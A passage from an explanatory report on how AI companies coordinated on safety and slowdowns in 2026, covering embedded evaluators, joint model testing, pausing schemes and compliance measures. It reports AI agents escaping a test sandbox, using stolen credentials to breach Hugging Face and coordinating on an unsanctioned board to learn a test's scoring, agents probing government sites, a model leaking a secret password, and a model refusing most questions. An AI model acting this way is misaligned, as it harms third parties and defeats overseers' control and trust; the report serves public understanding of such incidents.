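The laboratory Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same criticism of the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage employees from reporting something awkward.

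Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research called this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the arrangement.

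Mowshowitz concluded that the programme was valuable but did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord, without mentioning what Altman had said on 12 September. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some of the programme's terms are good. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

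### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

On 5 November METR published an early result of its access to Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, which is the recursive self-improvement that Amodei had given as a reason for slowing down.

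METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts could reasonably disagree.

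In the spring pilot, by contrast, METR said that none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the pilot report. The pilot dealt with misbehaving AI agents, whereas the November assessment dealt with how Anthropic speeds up its research, which is far more useful to a competitor. Anthropic's reason for redacting is the problem Ding modelled, in which a warning about danger also helps rivals catch up. This problem will probably recur whenever evaluators study the speed of development, since the best evidence about speed is often a description of how to achieve it.

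Still, METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In November it also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. After an earlier review of the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. NPR reported that the November assessment had led to new calls for regulation, one of the effects Amodei's theory predicts from publishing risk analyses.

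### Imitation or shared pressure

Several companies that adopt the same practice may be copying a leader, or responding to the same law, scandal or staff revolt. Timing helps to distinguish the two, because imitation is more likely when a rival acts before anyone else demands it. The details of a policy also help, because a company that only wants to satisfy a regulator has little reason to copy the burdensome parts of a competitor's policy. The most direct evidence would be the messages from recruits that Amodei describes, matched with the dates on which rivals changed course, but nobody has published any such evidence.

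OpenAI's 2023 framework is the strongest evidence that other companies imitated Anthropic. It came within three months of Anthropic's, before companies promised governments at Seoul that they would publish such frameworks. But OpenAI later wrote that its approach draws on the proposal "first introduced by METR", so both companies may have been following METR's advice. The nine frameworks published after Seoul are weaker evidence, because those companies had already promised to publish one.

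California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish such frameworks, and OpenAI wrote its later document to comply with Californian and EU law. Anthropic says that the voluntary frameworks helped inform these rules, and Williams and Freund agree. If so, the most lasting effect of Anthropic's example may have been to give legislators something to copy, whether or not it changed recruits' preferences.

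In the case of embedded evaluators, several pressures arrived at once. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic in the week of Amodei's pledge and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Several colleagues publicly supported him, including Evan Hubinger, a safety lead, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Nolan adds that politicians were discussing urgent regulation and that researchers had found an earlier OpenAI incident, in which agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki. OpenAI was already changing its practices. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had said in August it was rewriting its main safety document, after the attack and after finding that an upcoming model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

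OpenAI would therefore probably have tightened something without Anthropic. Anthropic's example explains the form of OpenAI's promise better than it explains what OpenAI delivered. Altman offered "employee-like access" within hours of Amodei using the phrase, but two months later OpenAI offered narrower terms than Anthropic's. If competition for staff were as strong as Amodei believes, OpenAI should have wanted to match those terms. A clearer test would be whether Google or Meta gives evaluators employee-like access that goes beyond the White House Accord, without a scandal of its own prompting it.

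### The cost of another racer

Any influence Anthropic has on its rivals has to be weighed against its contribution to the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually meant less safety, and a company that joins to set an example still adds a team. Such a company also gives cautious researchers a respectable reason to build the technology they fear.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked those researchers to leave in an open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He wrote that safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with making the next model easier to ship. Every American company believes it must win the race because only it will use the technology morally, and the United States and China reason the same way about each other. Bengio rejects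 this reasoning in both cases, arguing that none of the companies and neither country is prepared to build AI safely. He also does not expect sufficient regulation in time, although the companies are asking for it.

Bengio admits that staff inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. They could leave for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in recruiting them, though LawZero has no shareholders.

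Amodei defends staying in AI development by arguing that, when many organizations can build powerful AI, the danger depends on how they build it, including their safeguards, training and willingness to hold a model back. If Anthropic makes those choices well and others copy some of them, he reasons, the total risk is lower than if Anthropic did not exist. He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build AI first and because the benefits are so large. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

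The disagreement depends largely on how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. The benefits are real but modest so far: a framework that rivals copied in outline, some safeguards against weapons misuse that other companies also adopted, and evaluators at two companies. But METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic is now accelerating quickly, and Meta's arrival at the frontier shows that others will chase whoever leads. Amodei's argument is strongest if OpenAI and Google would have reached the same point at nearly the same time anyway, and much weaker if competition from Anthropic made them hurry. Nolan reports that Anthropic is under competitive pressure too, with some former employees saying that competition from OpenAI has strained its mission.

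Bengio's advice carries its own risk, because the race to the top depends on staff who care about safety. If they leave quietly, their employers lose the internal pressure to improve. Coxon instead resigned publicly, which added to that pressure days before Anthropic made its pledge. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes another kind of departure, from Anthropic to METR, which now has staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Benton expected competition to make every frontier company underinvest in safety, and doubted that the public would support restraint while it could not see what was happening inside them.

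## Talks and joint projects between rival companies

An AI company can ask its rivals directly for a promise, a warning or a common pause, rather than only set an example and wait to see how much of it they copy. AI companies tried several such arrangements before 2026, and these give a fair idea of what competitors will agree to voluntarily.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The oldest example is a promise in the Charter that OpenAI published in 2018, when it was still a small non-profit laboratory. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project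 and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

On paper, OpenAI's promise is more generous than a conditional commitment, because the rival has to promise nothing in return. In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, OpenAI was promising to feel no enmity towards a careful rival, which would leave OpenAI no reason to skimp on safety.

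However, OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival shared its values, whether it was careful enough, and how close it was to succeeding. In the same document, OpenAI committed to staying at the cutting edge because it thought advocacy alone would not be enough. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. But a clause that only OpenAI could trigger seems unlikely to change its incentives much.

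OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared them with the company's Charter and found no mention of its promise to step aside for a rival. OpenAI now expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This resembles the joint slowdown its chief executive would support five months later, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to any specific action towards any specific rival. The omission came at an awkward time, when investors, according to Desmarais, valued Anthropic, a rival that advertises its safety, about as highly as OpenAI.

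### Sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

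- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
- threats from people who try to break into a model or manipulate it
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

The Forum spent about a year agreeing on a narrow scope with the companies' experts and lawyers. Only members receive the information.

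Information about capabilities matters most for pacing. A company that finds its AI model can do something dangerous could warn its rivals in confidence, without alerting criminals. But in Ding's model, the warning may lead those rivals to speed up, so a company has more reason to share a jailbreak than a discovery about what its next AI model can do.

The little that the Forum has disclosed fits this. A year after the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gives no example of one company warning the others about a new capability, though the Forum might well keep such a warning secret. The Forum also plans to try sharing information with frontier companies outside its membership.

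The Frontier Model Forum also funds research. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) puts the total at more than $10 million, some of which paid for a test of models' abilities in virology. The work is useful, but the sum is tiny for this industry. Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, according to Quartz.

Members have also used the Forum against outsiders. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes an announcement by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 6 April 2026 that they would share methods of detecting Chinese attempts at distillation. Distillation means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Sharing these methods benefits all three companies without requiring any of them to slow development.

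### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and they published their results at the same time in August.

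OpenAI's tests fell into four groups.

| Test | What OpenAI looked for | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model puts its built-in and developer's rules above a user's demands | Generally well, and slightly better than o3 when the two conflicted |
| Jailbreaking | Whether a user can get round the safeguards that training gave the model | Less well than o3 and o4-mini |
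| Hallucination | Whether a model invents facts | They refused up to 70% of questions, and their accuracy was low when they did answer |
| Scheming | Whether a model deceives people in pursuit of a goal | Sonnet 4 was among the best, with o3. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off |

In one test of instruction hierarchy, the developer's message contained a secret password, and the tester tried to trick the model into revealing it, for instance by asking for a poem whose first letters would spell it out. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores. On a harder set, Opus 4 once identified the attack in its written reasoning and then revealed the password in its answer.

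Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some concerning behaviour, especially around misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that those two models and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. No model appeared seriously misaligned.

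Both companies published results favorable to their competitor, which makes the exercise more believable than most corporate testing. Heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* quotes Anthropic as writing that the work helped it improve its own tools. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought common standards would make them easier still.

The companies could learn only a limited amount from these tests, though. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models much better than the other's. OpenAI also took some attacks that people had devised against particular models and reused them on others, which might have had different weaknesses. It tested Claude through the same public interface that customers use, and it had already launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. So neither company learned anything about what the other was building, which it would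 need to know before agreeing to slow down.

Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools that same month. OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. It is mildly encouraging that the two companies finished a safety project during that dispute.

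### A scheme for pausing together

None of these projects required a company to stop doing anything, apart from OpenAI's old promise. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had worked out how several companies might stop together in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
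3. Other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause related work too.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put adequate precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

Under Anthropic's original safety framework, a company that found a danger would have paused alone and fallen behind its rivals. Under this arrangement the rivals pause too, so a company can report a danger without letting them get ahead. It may still have an incentive not to look very hard for dangers. Williams and Freund saw that incentive in Anthropic's old promise to pause, and it would be stronger if every failed test stopped a whole industry.

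Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and backed only by public pressure. In another, developers agree collectively to pause under stated conditions. In a third, they submit their models to a single auditor and all pause if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. They consider the idea promising but see practical and legal obstacles, especially competition law.

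### Anthropic asks for a brake

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that companies and governments build a way to slow frontier AI development together. Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing it. Clark told CNN that "all I have is a gas pedal", comparing AI development to driving a car.

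The post's evidence came from inside Anthropic. Quartz reported that Claude was contributing more than 80% of the code in the company's codebase, and that engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. In an internal survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. Self-reported productivity is weak evidence and merged code is an imperfect measure of progress, but Anthropic was well placed to observe what it was warning about.

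Clark and Favaro set demanding conditions for a credible slowdown. Several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They admitted that verification would be hard: "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". A company that carried on in secret while the others paused might take the lead. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the worked game, and Anthropic was asking for a way to catch cheating in time, the one thing that could change the dilemma without a court. It promised to organize discussions with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies over the following months and to publish the results.

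The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, and that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of innovation. The two positions are closer than the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* suggests when it presents them as rival approaches. Anthropic was asking how a slowdown could work, while OpenAI was saying who should have the authority to order one. Within two months both companies officially endorsed a request that the US government help build the means for a slowdown.

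### The attack on Hugging Face and the July letter

The attack on Hugging Face happened in between. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) recounts it as OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The models broke out of their closed test environment and used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's production systems, looking for the answers to the test. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, rather than to steal the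 answers.

Hugging Face, the victim, detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. This matters for any scheme like Alaga and Schuett's, which begins when a developer notices that its model has failed a test. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

On 28 July, days after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published their petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 signatures on the first day. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to create technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

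The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* stresses that the letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but were worried and wanted the option, with a third party's support when the time came. The wording probably helped the letter attract so many signatures, since people who disagreed about whether to slow down in 2026 could still agree to ask for a way to do so.

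The signatories included Amodei, Clark and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Zuckerberg opposed it. On the day Zhao signed, Zuckerberg complained that the other laboratories' discussion was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and he told the *New York Times* that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". Musk did not sign the letter either. Berkowitz observed in September that Musk had pointedly not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

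Critics objected at once. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if US laboratories paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said that the people signing ran the companies and "could just stop". His complaint is fair to Amodei, who had authority over a training schedule, but much less fair to the other thousand or so signatories, most of whom had no such authority. Signing let them tell their employers, and each other's, that a slowdown would have support among staff.

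### OpenAI pauses, and a researcher resigns

OpenAI was the first of the large companies to slow down after the attack, before any coordinated call to do so. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources into safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company was slowing both the development and release of new models because of concerns about security and alignment.

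Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that month to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He conceded that the comparison fails at the crucial point, because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down and any of them could still overtake. Some plans might have a similar effect. The White House was preparing to vet frontier models before their wide release. Hassabis had proposed in July that a standards body test models from across the industry, and other AI leaders had endorsed his proposal.

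Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. His resignation helped trigger the events of that week because Hubinger publicly agreed that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI believed AI could wipe out humanity, which made the warning hard to dismiss as one unhappy employee's opinion. By the weekend, with midterm elections 51 days away, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI.

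At a meeting that week, Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work, perhaps together with other laboratories, though he did not know whether all of them would agree. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, cites Bloomberg for this and also reports an interview that Altman gave *Fortune* on Friday 11 September. Asked why he did not get into a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and work out a plan, Altman replied, "I think that will happen," and declined to "pre-announce private discussions". He also said that a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable and that OpenAI should not push capabilities much further until it understood and controlled its models better.

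### Nine hours on 12 September

The next day's agreement was therefore less spontaneous than it looked. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published his three-step plan and asked every frontier company to act as though the Hugging Face attack had been its own. The other three replied over the rest of the day, in the order Berkowitz gives.

| Who, and when | What he wrote | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
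| Musk, about 11 a.m. | "Dario is right", with a quotation from the essay | Which parts of the plan he accepted |
| Altman, 12:30 p.m. | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | How much to slow down, and for how long |
| Hassabis, 7 p.m. | The essay points the right way, but "the details need working through" | The details |

None of these messages contained a number, a date or a way to check compliance. Berkowitz's claim that the moguls had "vowed to limit themselves" overstates what they said. They had agreed only that somebody ought to limit all of them. Musk's three words still surprised people who follow the industry, because he had refused to join earlier calls. In a stag hunt, an endorsement from the least likely rival matters more than another from Altman.

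Amodei's company brought in embedded evaluators in October, and at the end of November he outlined a law and announced a training delay. Altman also promised evaluators, and in the interview released that Saturday he disclosed a costlier decision to postpone OpenAI's share sale beyond 2026. He said OpenAI could do its safety work better as a private company. The postponement plausibly makes restraint easier, because a public company must report regularly to investors, who would notice a paused product. But Altman gave the interview on Friday, before Amodei's essay appeared, so the postponement cannot have been a response to it.

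In early November Altman told the United Nations Security Council that developers should defer training unless they could make an "extremely strong case" for human control, in the words of EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). This is a stricter test than anything he had written on 12 September. It would put the burden of proof on the developer before training starts, when there is no model to examine.

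Musk and Hassabis have achieved less. Their companies signed the White House Accord, which does not limit the pace of AI development, and neither SpaceXAI nor Google is known to have announced a delay of its own in response to the essay. Hassabis no longer ran the laboratory, so he could only recommend a delay.

### What has actually slowed down

By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had between them announced three slowdowns since the attack.

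| When | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier training and the release of new models | Security and alignment concerns after the escape from its test environment |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | A need for additional safeguards, after agents acted unexpectedly on government websites |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | A higher standard of alignment and security |

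OpenAI paused training in September, two weeks after Altman's endorsement, but the immediate cause was its agents' behavior on government websites. On Friday 25 September the company disclosed that it was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had searched federal websites and gathered and distributed information in ways nobody had asked for. The evaluator Transluce added that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site, but OpenAI did not confirm this. OpenAI stopped training hours after its disclosure. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to "hit pause" again. OpenAI's statement did not set a minimum length for the pause or name an outsider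 to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

Altman's words may have made the pause more likely, since OpenAI would have looked foolish if it had carried on right after calling for slower development. But OpenAI had also paused in August, when it had made no such call. The simpler explanation is that it paused both times because its agents had misbehaved.

Anthropic's delay is more likely to be a result of the campaign. Amodei announced it on 30 November in a long essay about legislation, and both *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) treated it as the essay's main news. Anthropic put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a new model learns from an enormous body of data, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security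 around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that no incident, or suspicion of one, prompted the decision. Amodei presented the delay as one of several first steps towards following his proposed law voluntarily.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Commercially, that is reasonable. By METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, six weeks of progress in late 2026 equalled about twelve weeks a year or two earlier. But six weeks is much less impressive as time for safety research, since Amodei had written in September of gaining a year or two. The announcement also covered only pretraining, so Anthropic could keep improving the models it had already pretrained. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought that readers who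 saw only a delay were missing the other sacrifices Anthropic had accepted, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic burned a little of its lead. It did not make the six-week delay depend on a rival doing the same, and no rival matched it as part of a bargain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, approved of the direction but thought the step did not go nearly far enough. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project believe that the risk can become very small only after many years of slower development, and they want AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Whether the delay seems a useful first step or merely symbolic depends mostly on how long one expects alignment to take.

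### No written pact on pace

The companies have not published any written agreement to limit the pace of development, and the pact that Altman hinted at had not appeared by early December. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, accusing them of an illegal deal to slow down, as AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. They would presumably have led with a signed agreement if they had one.

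The companies' later proposals also suggest that they had not yet agreed on shared standards. On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered as a "starting point" for such standards. By 8 December, OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but they disagreed about how to measure this and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026).

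In December, two companies began sharing data on how fast they are progressing, which companies need to know about each other if they mean to slow down together. The two had not settled what they would do with the data, but the exchange is new. The Forum's agreement covered dangerous capabilities but not the general speed of progress, and the joint tests of 2025 covered only models that anyone could buy.

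### Why these companies, and why then

Such talks had been conceivable since 2018. The situation changed in 2026 partly because the danger became visible. The Hugging Face attack had an identifiable victim, and Anthropic had admitted to milder incidents of its own, which made the risk harder for companies to discount than a theoretical one. In terms of the worked game, the attack lowered what each company expected to gain from racing. The July letter then showed each company that its rivals' own scientists were worried, which made it easier to believe that those rivals would slow down too.

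The companies also faced new political pressure. In early summer, the Trump administration restricted frontier models with few clear rules. Nolan describes how it forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. By September, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. If so, the companies were comparing a joint slowdown with whatever Congress might impose before an election, rather than with an unrestricted race. Their fear could still be sincere, but their enthusiasm for a slowdown might fade if the threat of legislation does.

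OpenAI had a further reason that no other company shared. It had paused training in August while its rivals continued, so it stood to gain more than they did from a general slowdown. That made OpenAI easy to recruit, and Altman may have been persuaded before he read the essay.

The group's small size helped. In the stag hunt, having three rivals instead of five lowers the trust a company needs in each of them from about 92% to about 87%. Four men who have known each other for years, all based in countries with friendly governments, can exchange assurances in an afternoon by posting on X. But this calculation applies only if the group can safely ignore everyone outside it.

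Meta would have been the fifth company, but Zuckerberg had been arguing against the other four since July. That month, Nvidia and Microsoft had joined Meta in supporting a letter in favor of open weights, the practice of releasing models for anyone to download and modify. An agreement among developers can do little to control a model once it is public. Two days after the endorsements, Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement rare but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

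No Chinese company took part either, and Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of heart in China. The absence of Chinese companies limits how much even the most willing participants can slow down. Amodei wrote in September that democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, and in his November essay he wrote that this lead was rarely more than six to twelve months.

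## What an agreement would limit and how it could be checked

If several companies agree to slow down, each needs to know what counts as keeping the agreement. OpenAI has paused training twice since August and Anthropic has put off pretraining by six weeks, but these facts don't show which has slowed down more. What one company sincerely considers restraint may look to another like racing, which would undermine the trust that a stag hunt requires. A numerical standard would settle some of these disputes, and companies could also use it to determine when they may speed up again.

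Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked for something similar before the September endorsements. Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

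A useful limit must correspond closely to the danger, and outsiders must be able to check compliance before a breach does harm. Most proposed limits meet one of these requirements better than the other.

### Computing power

Training compute is the easiest thing for an agreement to limit in a way that can be checked. It is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and anyone who knows how many chips ran, how fast and for how long can estimate it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use 10^26 operations as a threshold for frontier models. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of that size takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. A company would have trouble hiding such a run from its staff or its electricity supplier.

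But frontier models no longer need to exceed that threshold. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in early December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, and often far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate. The reason is better software, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, as Epoch AI explains in its work on measuring capabilities.

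Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June. That would cover more models, but a run of that size would be easier to hide because it needs only 2,900 of the same chips for 100 days.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that lawmakers were relying too much on the scale of pretraining, because companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model spends more computation on each answer after training. That warning has held up well. Caputo also saw signs that progress in pretraining was stalling, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining improved quickly in 2026.

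### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Companies could instead agree to stop when a model can do something specific and dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test of whether a model helps people carry out an attack with biological weapons. Novices simulate the core steps of an attack with and without the model, and testers measure how much it raises their success rate. Many safety frameworks already rely on tests like this.

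These tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they can be too slow, as Anthropic's laboratory trials were. A company that wants to stay below a threshold also has little reason to draw out its model's full abilities, and several frameworks do not require it to try. An outside team with enough access and time could expose a half-hearted test by getting better results from the same model.

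### AI's share of the research, and a waiting period

An agreement could limit recursive self-improvement directly, since it is the main reason for urgency. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents involved, and how a company allocates its compute. Anthropic also published a snapshot of its own figures.

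The share of research done by AI has no natural unit. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but the engineers who decided which experiments to run may have done the work that mattered most. METR avoided this problem by estimating how much faster capabilities were advancing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate was about two times, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. If an agreement allowed companies to advance capabilities up to twice as fast as before, an estimate with that range could not distinguish a company well within the limit from one 50% over it. A rival also could not check METR's estimate against the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

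A waiting period would remove much of the need for measurement. Amodei suggests that after a company trains a much stronger model, it should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the model to help build the next one. Evaluators could examine the new model during that time. Checking compliance would require knowing when training ended and having a record of who used the model for what.

The wait also has more effect as research speeds up. Suppose each generation takes six months to build and depends on help from the one before. A 90-day wait stretches the cycle to nine months, which cuts the pace by a third. If AI shortens the building time to two months, the wait stretches the cycle to five months and cuts the pace by 60%. Even if building took no time, a company could complete only about four generations a year, though each could still be a bigger advance than the last.

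Anthropic had new unreleased models in August, September and November 2026. Under a 90-day rule, it could not have used the August model for capabilities work until November, if that model counted as "much stronger" than its predecessor. That phrase is the rule's main weakness, because a company could advance in many small steps, none of which triggers the wait. A company could also use an unfinished version of a model before the 90 days begin.

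### Perplexity

OpenAI prefers a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Testers take the probabilities p₁ to p_N that it assigned to the N tokens that actually came next, and calculate:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

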